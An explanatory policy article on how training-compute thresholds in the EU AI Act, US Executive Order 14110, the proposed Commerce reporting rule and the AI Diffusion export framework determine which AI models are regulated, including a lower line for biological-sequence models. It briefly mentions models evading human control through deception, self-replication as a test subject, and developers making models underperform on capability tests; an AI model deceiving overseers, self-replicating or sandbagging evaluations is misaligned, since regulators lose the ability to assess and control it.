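# How training-compute thresholds come to cover all frontier AI training

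## Training compute and how laws use it to draw a boundary

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that applies a duty to AI models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Governments began to adopt such rules in 2023. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October of that year, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, pose "systemic risk" if they were trained with more than 10^25 operations.

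These rules are meant to address particular dangers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, quotes the executive order's list: models that help non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception. But a developer can work out whether its model passes 10^26 operations without considering weapons or hacking, and a model above that threshold is covered even if it could help with neither. Whether a rule justified by particular dangers becomes, in practice, a rule over every large training run depends on how closely training compute tracks those dangers and how that relationship changes with the technology.

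### What the number counts

Training a model means running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Each adjustment takes many steps of arithmetic, mostly on numbers with a fractional part, called floating-point operations. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, reaching the EU line would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, and reaching the US line would take about 530,000. Real runs need more because chips in large clusters work well below their peak speed. The distinction between total operations and speed also mattered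 legally, because the executive order set a separate reporting line for computing clusters in operations per second, so a company could own a reportable cluster without having a reportable model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total. A developer can count hardware use:

C = N × L × H × U

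Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak which the run achieves. Alternatively, for a dense transformer (a common design for language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text), the developer can use the size of the model and of its training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

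Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example. Meta released it in 2024 as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nearly four times the EU threshold but a little over a third of the US one, although both governments justified their thresholds by citing large-scale harm.

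Compute is a different measure from model size because the formula also counts training tokens. One of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A model more than six times larger, with 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Lawyers and engineers have disagreed about which operations belong in the total. Developers begin with one very large run, called pre-training, and then improve the model through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total in 2024 and re-measuring every modified version would have burdened many small developers. The AI Act counts both phases, along with the compute used to generate synthetic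 training data. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) observe that synthetic data and "self-play", in which a model learns from its own attempts, blur the boundary between the phases. Even when it is clear what to count, a run near the threshold could fall on either side of it, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

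### From operations to danger

The case for using training compute, a count of operations, as a sign of danger is that compute correlates with a model's loss, loss correlates with ability, and ability correlates with risk.

Loss measures the error in a model's predictions, such as how badly a language model guesses the next word of a text it has not seen before. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found that loss falls smoothly as compute, parameters and data increase together, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion, so a developer can forecast the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it. Scaling laws are generalisations from past models and may not hold for future ones. They also describe prediction error rather than how well a model performs the tasks, harmful or otherwise,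 that people want done.

The relation between loss and ability is less regular. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that scoring may explain the jumps but argues that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, for example when a sum must be exactly right. Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and ability. According to the studies that Heim and Koessler cite, it can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost.

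Risk, in turn, depends on many things outside the model, including whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, how many malicious actors there are and how skilled they are, and how well institutions cope with failures. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Erben and colleagues have since reported that the correlation between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, partly because newer models improve their answers by computing for longer when they respond to a user, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

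Regulators have kept using training compute largely for practical reasons. Tests of ability can't be run until a model exists, their results can shift with small changes in the wording of a question, and they can rarely prove that an ability is absent. A developer can also make a model do badly on purpose. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it from usage records without seeing how the model works. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in their own safety frameworks, instead tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do.

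Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an initial filter and tests of ability to decide which safeguards a model needs. The drawback is that developers would have to notify the regulator about every model above the threshold and test it, even if it turned out to be harmless. They could then drop their precautions if the results were reassuring.

### Scope by danger and scope by breadth

A rule with hazard-based scope covers models because of a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, while a rule with generality-based scope covers them because they are large or broadly capable, whatever danger they pose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts an experiment with MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for drug discovery. Researchers had it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands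 of candidates, including known agents and new compounds that it predicted to be as deadly or deadlier. Someone would still have to make and deliver the substances, but a rule on models that can design chemical weapons would clearly cover MegaSyn. A rule on general-purpose models would not, because MegaSyn only designs molecules, and small specialised models of this kind need far less compute than a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

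A model can also take a lot of compute to train without being general-purpose. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with an ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Its guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech. Although a threshold based on compute alone would include this model, it is out of scope because it performs only a narrow set of tasks.

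The EU came to generality-based scope late. As the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) recounts, the drafters of the AI Act originally built it around AI systems and the contexts in which people use them. Lawmakers added the parallel regime for general-purpose models, with its compute thresholds, after models such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Whether a model falls under this definition therefore depends largely on whether it is at the frontier, and regulators don't have to show a named hazard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold in similarly neutral terms, as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and places those above it under more scrutiny. On that description,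 a threshold's connection to any danger depends entirely on the choice of quantity and value.

### What moves while the line stands still

A fixed threshold is a set number of operations. Its coverage changes even if legislators never amend it, because frontier training runs grow, compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

Growth at the frontier has been the most visible of these. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest run goes from the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the US threshold of 10^26 in roughly twenty months. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the US threshold, which its drafters designed to cover future models. The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly. Only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, whereas *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*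 counts more than 200.

As hardware prices fall, more developers can afford to train models above a compute threshold. The amount of compute per dollar has doubled about every 2.1 years for the graphics processors used in machine learning. Heim and Koessler estimate the hardware cost of a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments and assuming what they call a rather optimistic rental price. If the doubling continued, the same run would cost $7 million about seven years later, and many more companies could afford it. The lower price would not make their models more dangerous, since a given number of operations produces the same ability at any price. For this reason, Heim and Koessler suspect a misunderstanding in the AI Act, which lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for amending its threshold.

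Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites widely varying estimates of this reduction, from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At these rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations at one date would take 10^25 between seven months and a little over two years later.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model that keeps price and algorithms apart. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b, and that budget yields a performance p:

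b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so that p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h stands for hardware price-performance and f_a for algorithmic efficiency, and both improve over time. A compute threshold is a fixed value of b, the amount of training compute. Cheaper hardware reduces the investment needed to reach the threshold, but doesn't change how well a model trained with that much compute performs. Better algorithms improve performance at every value of b, including values below the threshold.

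Pilz and colleagues derive two consequences. More actors can reach any given performance (the access effect), and every actor gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Since the largest investors also benefit, they stay ahead and tend to encounter new abilities first, including dangerous ones. This is probably the best argument for setting a threshold at the frontier, because watching the largest runs gives a good chance of seeing a new danger before it spreads. But Pilz and colleagues write that oversight of large investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", after which the same abilities become available to others at lower cost.

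A fixed line can cover too many models and miss dangerous ones at the same time because developers use different methods. If everybody used the same algorithms and only one ability were dangerous, the line would be either too low or too high, but not both. Suppose the line is at 10^25 FLOP, and a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP with older methods but only 5 × 10^24 with new methods that are twenty times as efficient. The line then covers a model trained with the older methods at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which lacks the ability, and misses one trained with the new methods at 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which has it. A compute line also misses dangerous specialised models such as MegaSyn, and models that began well below the line and became dangerous through post-training that used little compute.

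Sources disagree on whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold in response. *The Closing Window* holds that the threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it, but concedes that the approach would probably fail altogether once a single consumer graphics card was enough to train one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. Erben and colleagues also favour a threshold that follows the frontier. They find it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of ability with a compute threshold and recommend using one to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) similarly describes the covered models as the most advanced "at that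 point in time".

Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise the threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, but a lower threshold would also cover start-ups and academics. Society may also learn to manage an ability that once seemed alarming, which would justify a higher threshold. Which way to move it depends on what it is for. A regulator who wants to track a danger has to lower it, while one who wants to track the leading developers has to raise it or replace it with a relative threshold, which moves with the largest or most capable model. Either policy still covers the largest training runs, so in practice the choice affects only smaller ones. The largest runs would be exempt only if the law added a further test of danger, set the threshold above the whole frontier, or was repealed.

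Some proposals try to avoid this choice by counting effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. A threshold of 10^25 operations, with 2023 as the reference year, would then continue to correspond to roughly the same level of ability as algorithms improve. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure the gain, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

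### When the duty begins

Two laws with the same number can still differ in coverage, because the number says nothing about which event brings the duty into force.

A rule can take effect when a developer plans a training run. The executive order required reports on planned as well as ongoing activities. The EU guidelines ask developers to estimate their total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose requiring this notice when a developer commits resources to pre-training. Early notice gives a regulator time to ask about security during training, when thieves could steal the model. But nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, and forecasts of specific abilities remain unreliable. A duty at the planning stage therefore has to depend on the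 size of the training run or another feature of the plan, even if its purpose is to prevent a particular harm.

Once training has finished, the total compute is known and evaluators can test the model directly for dangers. The executive order's requirement to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, only makes sense once there is a model to test. A rule that applied only after training could be more selective, but it would not regulate the training run itself.

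Placing a model on the market is another distinct event. In the EU, it means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Access through an online interface is enough, and the developer's location doesn't matter. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The EU's early notice is also tied to market placement, because the Commission expects it from developers who train "with a view to placing the model on the market". Such a rule can apply to a Californian company that sells in Europe, but it regulates the supply of frontier models, so it is less clearly a mandate over frontier training itself.

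A government can also impose duties when trained parameters, or the computing service that produces them, are exported. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 came close to this. It would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and the technical criteria for such models could include an amount of compute. Coverage would therefore have depended on the hazard, possibly the amount of compute, and whether the customer was foreign, since an American company could do the same training run without being reported under the rule.

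## The 10^26 line in US federal rules, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a dangerous kind of model and then used a count of operations to determine who would be regulated. Section 3(k) calls such a model a "dual-use foundation model". It learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety.

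Only the last element concerns danger, and it is open-ended because the order lists weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as examples of serious risk. Safeguards do not exempt a model, so one that refuses to help with a weapon still fits the definition if it is able to help. To apply this test, a developer would have to remove a finished model's safeguards, try easy modifications and see what it could then do. But the order also required reports on training that was still being planned, when there was no model to test.

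Section 4.2(b) avoided the problem by setting a numerical threshold. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define and regularly update the technical conditions that would make a model subject to reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary defined them, companies had to report on "any model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. This interim test does not mention weapons, hacking, breadth or parameter count.

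A lawyer could argue that the definition still applied and that the number merely narrowed it. Section 4.2(a) places the reporting duty on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", so a company that spent 2 × 10^26 operations on a speech transcription system might have claimed to be exempt. The words "any model" support the opposite reading. This mattered little in practice in 2023, since the companies planning runs of that size were building general language models. Under the interim conditions, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations clearly had nothing to report, even if the model matched section 3(k) in every respect, including skill at breaking into computer systems. The number thus made the duty much narrower at first than the definition alone would have.

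The order's provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies explicitly uses training compute and hardware as a proxy for a hazard. Section 4.2(c) concerns models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the Secretary determined which models those were, the order treated a model as having such capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations on a computing cluster above a set size.

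### What companies had to report

A company above the line had to describe its ongoing and planned training and the physical and digital security around it. It also had to state who owned and held the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy, and how it protected them. It had to report the results of its red-team tests and explain what it had done to improve those results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had already run on four subjects: help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order didn't require companies to run any of these tests. The dangers still affected what a report had to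 contain, though they no longer affected who had to file one.

Computing clusters had a separate line. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training had to report its location and total computing power. The machines had to be in a single data centre and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Such a cluster could reach the 10^26-operation line for models in about twelve days at peak speed, or in three to five weeks at a third to a half of that speed. It would have needed roughly 320,000 of the A100 chips described in the previous section.

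### The Defense Production Act and the proposed Commerce rule

An executive order needs a statute behind it to bind private companies. President Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry to judge whether it can supply the national defence. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, used this power to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

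In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Its legal reasoning was that defence contractors would need large AI models to remain competitive, so the government had to know how many companies were building them and whether it should stimulate more development. The Bureau argued that the government also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment and secure enough against hackers. The reasoning has little to do with the dangers in section 3(k), and the Bureau mentions hostile states and non-state groups using AI to develop weapons only at the end.

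The statute affects the rule's scope. Proof that a model is harmless would be a good reason to exempt it from a law against dangerous models, but not from a survey of industrial capacity, because a defence contractor might want to buy a capable and harmless model. A law that authorises the government to study an industry therefore leads naturally to a rule that covers every large developer.

In its introduction to the proposed rule, the Bureau says the rule is meant for dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, and the rule repeats the definition from section 3(k). But the clause that triggers a notification refers to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. The definition matters only afterwards, when the Bureau sends the company questions about its dual-use foundation models. The order had allowed the Secretary to replace the interim number with other technical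 conditions, perhaps ones closer to measuring danger, but more than ten months later the Bureau proposed the same number.

Companies would have notified the Bureau every quarter of runs under way or planned for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The rule would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, as well as any individual located in the United States. It could also have applied to universities, since its definition of "company" included academic institutions. Unlike the EU's rules, it didn't depend on placing a model on the market, so it would have applied to models that companies trained but never released.

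The Bureau also counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, although the rule refers to a single "run" and doesn't specify whether developers should add successive runs together. For clusters, it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. A company could then not have avoided reporting a cluster by splitting it between neighbouring buildings. The Bureau left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

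### Who was above the line

In 2024 the 10^26 line covered hardly any developers. None had officially reported a model above it by July, and the outside estimates that Heim and Koessler cite put the largest known models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, between 10^25 and 10^26. The Bureau agreed in September that the line exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them technology companies with ample resources. It also estimated that the rule would require about 5,000 hours of work a year from all respondents combined, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

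These figures describe the models and companies of 2024, and the Bureau expected them to change. It wrote that the number of covered persons would grow as the technology advanced, but that the Secretary would update the technical conditions, which "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". That reads like a plan to raise the threshold as more companies reached it, but neither the order nor the proposed rule committed the government to raising it or included a formula for doing so. Models above 10^26 did arrive after 2024, but by then the duty no longer applied.

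### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the best-developed defence of this arrangement. They divide the design of such a rule into five questions: which risks it should counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to features of those models, what value of the metric should serve as the threshold, and what the rule should require above it. Executive Order 14110 defines the risks and models in section 3(k), the metric and threshold in section 4.2(b), and the requirements in section 4.2(a). A developer needs only the metric and threshold to tell whether it must report.

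Heim and Koessler accept that direct risk estimates, capability tests and measures of effective compute would all track risk more closely than training compute does. They still prefer training compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it early and outsiders can check it. The number of users would show how much could go wrong if a model failed, but nobody knows that number before release.

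Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer might lower its score on a particular test without making the model much less capable. If it cuts training compute while keeping the same design and algorithm, it gets a weaker model, which also poses less risk. Better algorithms let a developer cut compute without weakening the model, but they reply that such improvements are natural progress rather than evasion. That is a fair answer to the charge that companies would game the rule, but it doesn't address capable models that fall below the threshold.

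Other regulators use easily measured numbers in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration, and studies the site closely only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. In each case, crossing the threshold leads to an investigation that determines what should be done.

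Heim and Koessler therefore argue that the cruder the metric, the lighter and less final the requirements attached to it should be, and that the stricter the requirements, the higher the threshold should be. In their view, compute alone can trigger reports, tests and temporary precautions such as guarding the weights, but it should not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. They allow an exception where the threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies. Their example is requiring large cloud providers to check who their customers are.

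The best place for the line depends on which models the regulator wants to see. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed models below the frontier at 10^24 to 10^25 operations, those at the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26, and those above it, which nobody was yet known to have trained, at 10^26 to 10^27. A line below the frontier gives a wide margin of safety but burdens developers whose models later prove harmless. A line at the frontier lets a government check companies' claims about their current models. The US order set its line above the frontier, where unfamiliar abilities are most likely to appear, so it risked missing dangerous models that already existed.

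They add that a government should choose 10^26 only if it believes no current model has worrying abilities, even after post-training. It might also set the line about ten times lower than it otherwise would, in case developers later find better ways to improve models they have already trained.

### Whether the order kept to the condition

Heim and Koessler conclude that it did, and the text of the order supports them. The order required companies to report information. It did not require them to protect their weights in a particular way, test a model or delay a release, however much compute they used. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that reporting would still have put pressure on companies, because a developer with no tests or security measures to describe would look irresponsible to the regulator. They accept this pressure as long as a company can relax its security measures once it has shown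 that a model is safe enough.

The second stage of the filter, in which test results decide what happens next, is harder to find in the order. The order collected results but attached no consequences to them. It set no level of ability at which a developer would have to add safeguards, and no procedure for a developer to show that its model was harmless and stop reporting. The definition in Section 3(k) could have supplied a test for harmlessness if the drafters had also let developers use it to end their reporting duties.

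Under the proposed rule, a company could have stopped reporting only by giving up large training runs and large clusters. After its last notification of such activity, it would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. Even a company whose models had passed every test would have had to keep reporting while it trained above the threshold.

The order therefore selected training runs by compute but provided for little further assessment of them. This is a modest fault in a reporting duty, since an unnecessary report takes some staff time and gives the government a fuller picture of the industry. The order also began to address the gap by requiring the Department of Energy to develop tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological and other threats. But the reporting duty applied to every training run above 10^26 operations, regardless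 of any evidence about danger.

### The export line in the AI Diffusion Framework

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the revoked order. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce rule was still a proposal.

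A second federal rule with the same threshold had taken effect a week before the revocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of closed-weight models (those whose weights are unpublished) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it didn't depend on the order that President Trump revoked.

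The licence requirement was a much heavier duty than reporting. Companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 listed allies and partners could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions, except at sites in Macau or in countries of concern such as China. For companies based anywhere else, the Bureau would refuse a licence by default. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad using advanced chips subject to US controls. It did not cover access through online interfaces, because a customer who sends questions to a model never holds the weights. Someone who has the weights can copy them endlessly and remove the safeguards more easily.

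The Bureau justified the control by citing the familiar hazards, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, as well as military uses and mass surveillance. It called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if any became available. Its experts expected the next generation of models, those trained with 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

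But the Bureau also wrote that models below the line had already "shown concerning capabilities". It left them out because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, concern about existing models would have been a reason to set the line lower. The Bureau thought the danger began below the line, but it set the line where it thought export controls could still work.

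The January 2025 export rule also did not follow their principle that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. It nearly banned exports to companies from most countries at the same 10^26 threshold that had previously triggered only a report, and developers could not exempt a model by testing it for weapons or cyberattack skills. The exception for very high thresholds might justify this, since only a few developers were near 10^26 in January 2025, but that justification would weaken as more of them passed it, unless the threshold was raised.

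### How the line would have followed open-weight models

The Framework did allow the line to move. The control didn't apply to open-weight models. The Bureau knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, considered the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and judged that for now their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also saw no point in guarding a closed model weaker than an open-weight one, since a thief or a hostile government would just download the open-weight model. A July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had drawn a similar boundary, recommending audits especially for closed models more capable than advanced open-weight models.

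The legal text puts this into a note to the new entry on the export control list. A closed model is exempt if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Together with the fixed number, this gives:

licence line = the larger of 10^26 and C_open

C_open is the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model. If it were 4 × 10^25, the line would stay at 10^26. If a developer then published the weights of a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the line would rise to 3 × 10^26, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. An exporter could apply the test itself or ask the Bureau, relying on guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

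Under another note, people adapting an open-weight model could add up to 2 × 10^25 operations of training, or 25% of C_open if that was more, before the control applied to the result. 25% of C_open is the larger allowance when C_open exceeds 8 × 10^25 operations.

This relative line was unusual because it followed the best open-weight model rather than the largest training run. It covered only closed models that were ahead of the best open-weight model. If closed developers pulled ahead, more of their models would need licences, but if open-weight developers caught up, the control might cover nothing, however large or dangerous the models had become. The line could therefore rise above part or all of the frontier, although the Bureau had justified the control by the threats that frontier models pose.

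The wording would have caused problems. The Bureau explained that closed models "less powerful" than the best open-weight model need no licence, but the note compares numbers of operations. A closed developer with inefficient methods could use more operations than C_open and still produce a weaker model, which would be exempt under the explanation but not under the note. The note also doesn't specify whose methods, or which year's, determine how many operations are "needed". As algorithms improve, the number needed to match the same open-weight model falls, so the line could drop again, though never below 10^26. Because the benchmarks measure general ability, a closed model with mediocre average scores but exceptional skill at cyberattacks could have qualified for the exemption.

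The Framework's chip rules came closer to regulating frontier training itself. They required licences for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide and gave most countries outside the favoured group a cumulative allocation for 2025 to 2027. Companies in those countries could apply for a trusted status that would let them buy more. The Bureau wrote that the allocations would let buyers there "develop any AI models short of the frontier". A policy that began with concerns about weapons and cyberattacks thus came to limit frontier training in much of the world, whatever the model was for. American companies could still train models of any size in the United States.

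Exporters never had to comply with the control on weights. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month the Bureau announced that it was rescinding the whole Framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement.

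The federal government addressed frontier models again on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order creates a category of "covered frontier models", but according to the Congressional Research Service it relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing. It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

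## The lower US line for models trained on biological data

Executive Order 14110 set a second reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". This was 1,000 times lower than the general threshold, which applied to models of every kind. The drafters aimed the lower threshold at a single kind of model that they linked to biological weapons, so it is a good test of whether a compute threshold can be tied to one hazard.

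Biological sequences are strings of chemical letters. Proteins are built from 20 common amino acids, and DNA from four bases. Developers can train a model on these strings much as they train a language model on text, by hiding some letters and having the model predict them. *Foundation Models for AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Moldwin and Shehu, 2025) separates models that analyse existing biological data from generative models that propose new proteins, drugs or DNA. For example, AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold predict the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into, while ProGen designs proteins that should have a chosen structure or function.

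These tools help researchers develop vaccines and drugs, but they could also help someone make a weapon. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) that accurate predictions reduce the number of laboratory experiments a weapons programme needs, and that design tools might produce pathogens more transmissible or virulent than known ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a model could alter a dangerous sequence just enough to escape screening. Moulange and colleagues knew of no public case of such misuse. Because biological agents are hard to manufacture and deliver, they expected the risk to come first from skilled, well-funded groups such as state weapons programmes.

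### Why the line was lower and which models crossed it

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^23 operations, but the drafters may have based it on the training compute of the leading biological models in 2023. The largest known one had used about 6 × 10^23 operations, so the general threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them. A threshold of 10^23 was above almost every existing biological model, just as 10^26 was above almost every existing general model. The order cites no evidence that biological models become dangerous at 10^23 operations.

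The estimate for the largest model comes from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 survey of nearly a hundred models. The model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on one trillion protein tokens. The formula for dense transformers gives:

C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is six times the threshold. But Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap developed the model, and its recorded training ran from January to June 2023, before President Biden signed the order. The US government could therefore hardly have made anyone report the only model the survey identified above the threshold. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

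American developers soon passed this threshold. Biohub reports that ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters, was trained with more than 10^24 operations, over ten times the threshold. ESM3 works with the structure and function of proteins as well as their sequences, so its developers might have questioned whether their data were "primarily" sequences. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. The same formula gives roughly 2 × 10^24 operations for Evo 2, although it is less exact here because the model is not a standard transformer.

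How quickly others would have followed depends on how fast the compute used for biological models was growing. The 2024 survey found that it had grown eightfold to tenfold a year, which would take a developer from 10^22 to the line in about a year. A later analysis by Epoch AI found slower growth among the largest models of two types. Their compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 for protein language models and about 2.2-fold a year since 2022 for specialised tools, with wide margins of error. At the 3.7-fold rate, the same developer would need about 21 months.

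### Whether more compute makes biological models more capable

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for general models but were unsure about the lower one for models trained on biological data. They write that a threshold for a single field makes sense only if compute is closely related to risk in that field and the threshold doesn't cover too many developers. They thought a threshold might suit large language models trained on biological sequences, but they found little research on scaling laws for these models or for specialised tools.

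Later research supports part of the case for the threshold. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that the prediction error of these models falls with scale along a regular curve, much as it does for text models. It also finds that they still seem undertrained after more training than would be optimal for a text model. The Epoch survey notes that xTrimoPGLM-100B beat smaller models on most benchmarks.

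But lower prediction error doesn't ensure that a model will do better at a particular biological task. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis in which performance improved predictably with scale on only 39% of 46 tasks, and says comparable research on biological data is largely missing. In chemistry, according to *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), the apparent effect of scale depends strongly on which task and measure researchers choose. Specialised design can also matter more than size. NTI (2026), a security organisation, describes a benchmarking study in which general-purpose DNA models predicted gene expression less well than specialised models, though fine-tuning might close the gap.

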